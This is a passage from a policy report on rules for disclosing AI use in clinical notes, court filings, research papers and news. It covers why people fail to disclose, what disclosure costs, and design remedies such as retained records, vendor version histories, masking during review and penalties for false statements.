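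People also fail to disclose for reasons that involve no calculation. In the survey of 777 researchers in section 10, some saw their AI use as too normal to mention. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* reviews research on other reasons. People judge employees who use AI to be less competent and less motivated than those who get help from a person. Some authors who disclose their AI use feel shame, and students who feel guiltier about using AI are less willing to report it. Others forget. In one experiment, participants came up with ideas and wrote sentences partly with AI, and a week later they often misremembered which were their own. A rule that relies on memory will therefore produce false disclosures even from people who want to comply.

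### Costs beyond trust

Writing the model version on each document takes time, although nobody seems to have measured how much. If it took 30 seconds, the hospital group in section 9 would spend about 1,670 hours a year labelling its 200,000 notes by hand. That is slightly more than the 1,640 hours its clinicians would need to check every note from the 18 days when the model was faulty. Labelling by hand would not be worth the time unless such faults were common or the label shortened the search considerably.

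The burden is probably heaviest for people who go to court without a lawyer, though there seems to be no study of how AI disclosure rules affect them. A law firm can learn a judge's order once and reuse the disclosure wording, but a tenant fighting an eviction has to find and understand the order for a single case. The tenant may not know the difference between a product and a model, and may be using a free chatbot that doesn't show the version. If the judge can strike a filing because its certificate is incomplete, requiring the version could harm the tenant more than using the AI did.

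Readers may mistake a scientist's own prose for AI text when the scientist is writing in a second language. One participant in Akpinar and colleagues' study wrote of a human-written abstract, "I assumed this was written by a non-English speaker", and then decided that AI might have written it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* cites similar concerns about AI detectors and a warning that researchers may simplify their grammar to avoid false accusations.

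Disclosure rules can also require more of these scientists. The computer scientists surveyed in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* thought it more necessary to disclose that AI had translated a paper than that it had drafted parts of one. Under a rule based on this view, an author who wrote a whole paper in Portuguese and had AI translate it would have a stronger duty to disclose than a native English speaker whose chatbot wrote the introduction. Both the translation and the introduction may contain errors worth looking for.

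Vendors lose some secrecy. A full retained record of the Groningen tool's work, for example, would contain Epic's secret instructions to the model. A model's name reveals much less, but competitors can still learn from it which supplier a vendor uses, and customers can learn that an expensive product runs on a cheap model. Embarrassment over a cheap model is a weak reason for secrecy, because the information helps hospitals choose software.

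Finally, a named model is easier to manipulate. Someone who knows which model will process a document can privately test different wordings on that model until one produces the result they want. A company could do this with its contracts if it knew which model its auditors used to search them. The risk is greatest when an organisation announces its model in advance and keeps using the same version. A version number on finished work reveals less about what the organisation will use next.

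### Which designs lower the cost?

Each of these costs has at least one remedy, but every remedy gives something up:

| Design | Cost it lowers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Retained record instead of a public statement | Lost trust, manipulation | Readers' chance to judge for themselves |
| Automatic capture by the software | Time, errors of memory | Any record of AI used outside that software |
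| Version histories published by vendors | Burden on signers, including people without lawyers | Some commercial secrecy |
| Detail scaled to the stakes | Time spent on minor uses | A simple rule, and data on routine work |
| Masking during review | Prejudice against disclosed AI use | Reviewers' chance to look for typical AI errors |
| Neutral wording | Lost trust, shame | Explanation of what the AI did |
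| Penalties for false statements | The advantage of concealment | Some people's willingness to answer |

#### Records, software and vendors

A retained record works best when it replaces only the version disclosure. The hospital in section 1 could print "AI software helped to draft this summary" on the note and keep the version on file. Moving the use disclosure to the file too would avoid the loss of trust, but the rehabilitation clinic would lose its reason to compare the note with the drug chart. People may also be franker in a private record. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites evidence that people reveal more about themselves on a computer form than on paper or face to face, because they worry less about being judged. Lawyers may be less frank, since an opponent could try to obtain the record.

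The software can fill in most of that record automatically, which would save the physician's 30 seconds and avoid memory errors. But it would miss a paragraph the physician pasted in from a chatbot on a phone, and it would repeat any false model name a reseller returned.

If the software can't store the model version with each draft, a dated history from the vendor of the models it used can often be used instead. An entry might read "WardDraft used GPT-4o, version 2024-11-20, from 3 February to 18 May 2025". If chatbot companies were also required to publish such a history, the tenant could give the court just the product and the date.

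A vendor that wanted to hide its supplier could publish a code for each model version and give the key to a regulator. Hospitals would still learn when the model had changed, but if the developer announced a fault in GPT-4o, they would depend on the regulator to tell them which codes it affected.

#### How much detail, and for whom

Scaling the detail to the stakes lets people disclose less about a spelling correction than about a diagnosis. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* proposes making disclosure mandatory, recommended or optional for each research task, depending on how necessary researchers think it is. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes Resnik and Hosseini's proposal to require disclosure only when the AI use was intentional and substantial, such as when it produced evidence that affected the conclusions. Disclosing AI editing would be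 optional, which means many second-language writers would not have to report it. In a survey cited in the same paper, more than 90% of 5,229 academics accepted AI editing and translation under at least some conditions.

Authors choose the disclosure category themselves, and someone who fears losing readers' trust has a reason to call a rewritten argument "editing". Lists of tasks limit this mislabeling better than a word such as "substantial", because an investigator can later check whether the AI did a particular task.

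A disclosure can also give different readers different amounts of detail. In Prajod and colleagues' interviews, 15 of the suggested designs had a short disclosure with more information behind a link or icon. However, many people never open it. In another Trusting News experiment, only 44% of readers noticed labels that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon, compared with more than 80% for labels in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article. A newspaper that put its whole disclosure behind an icon would hide it from most readers. Putting only the model version there would do little harm, since the few people who need it will look for it.

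#### Masking and wording

A journal could hide the disclosure from reviewers until they had judged the paper, then show it to the editor. No one seems to have tested this in peer review. It would protect honest authors from a reviewer who dislikes AI, but Akpinar and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who see no disclosure may start to guess about AI use, and may guess wrongly about second-language writers. Telling reviewers that every paper has a disclosure on file, and that the editor will read it, might reduce the guessing. A journal also can't hide the use of a model that served as a research instrument.

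Neutral wording that still discloses AI use is hard to write. When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five disclosures, the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", which a third of respondents ranked first. But a disclosure isn't worth having if it reassures patients by leaving out the use of AI. This one doesn't mention AI, and "automated tools" could mean a spelling checker.

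A standard field is more promising. If every discharge note had a "Drafting software" line, filled in with "none" or "WardDraft", physicians wouldn't have to volunteer the information or work out how to word it without seeming to admit fault. They could still lose trust by naming a tool. Trusting News found that people were more comfortable with a label stating that a newsroom hadn't used AI than with one stating that it had, so "none" would probably remain the more attractive answer.

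#### Penalties for false statements

A penalty makes that attractive answer riskier when it is false. In the earlier calculation, silence was the better choice unless the chance of detection was above one in three. With a fine worth 0.6 of the work's value, a creator who hides the AI ends up with 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if the platform catches them, and can expect 1 − 1.2*p* overall. Hiding the AI is then no longer the better choice once the chance of detection reaches one in six. A retained record also helps, because an investigator can check the statement against it.

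The penalty works only if the rule requires an answer, because otherwise a lawyer who wanted to hide AI use would leave the field blank. The rule should also punish only people who knew their answer was false. A researcher can copy a version name from the screen and be wrong because the provider has redirected that name to another version, and a tenant may honestly believe that "ChatGPT" is a model. If such mistakes brought fines, careful people would write "unknown" even when they had a good idea of the version, and investigators would lose some of the most useful answers.
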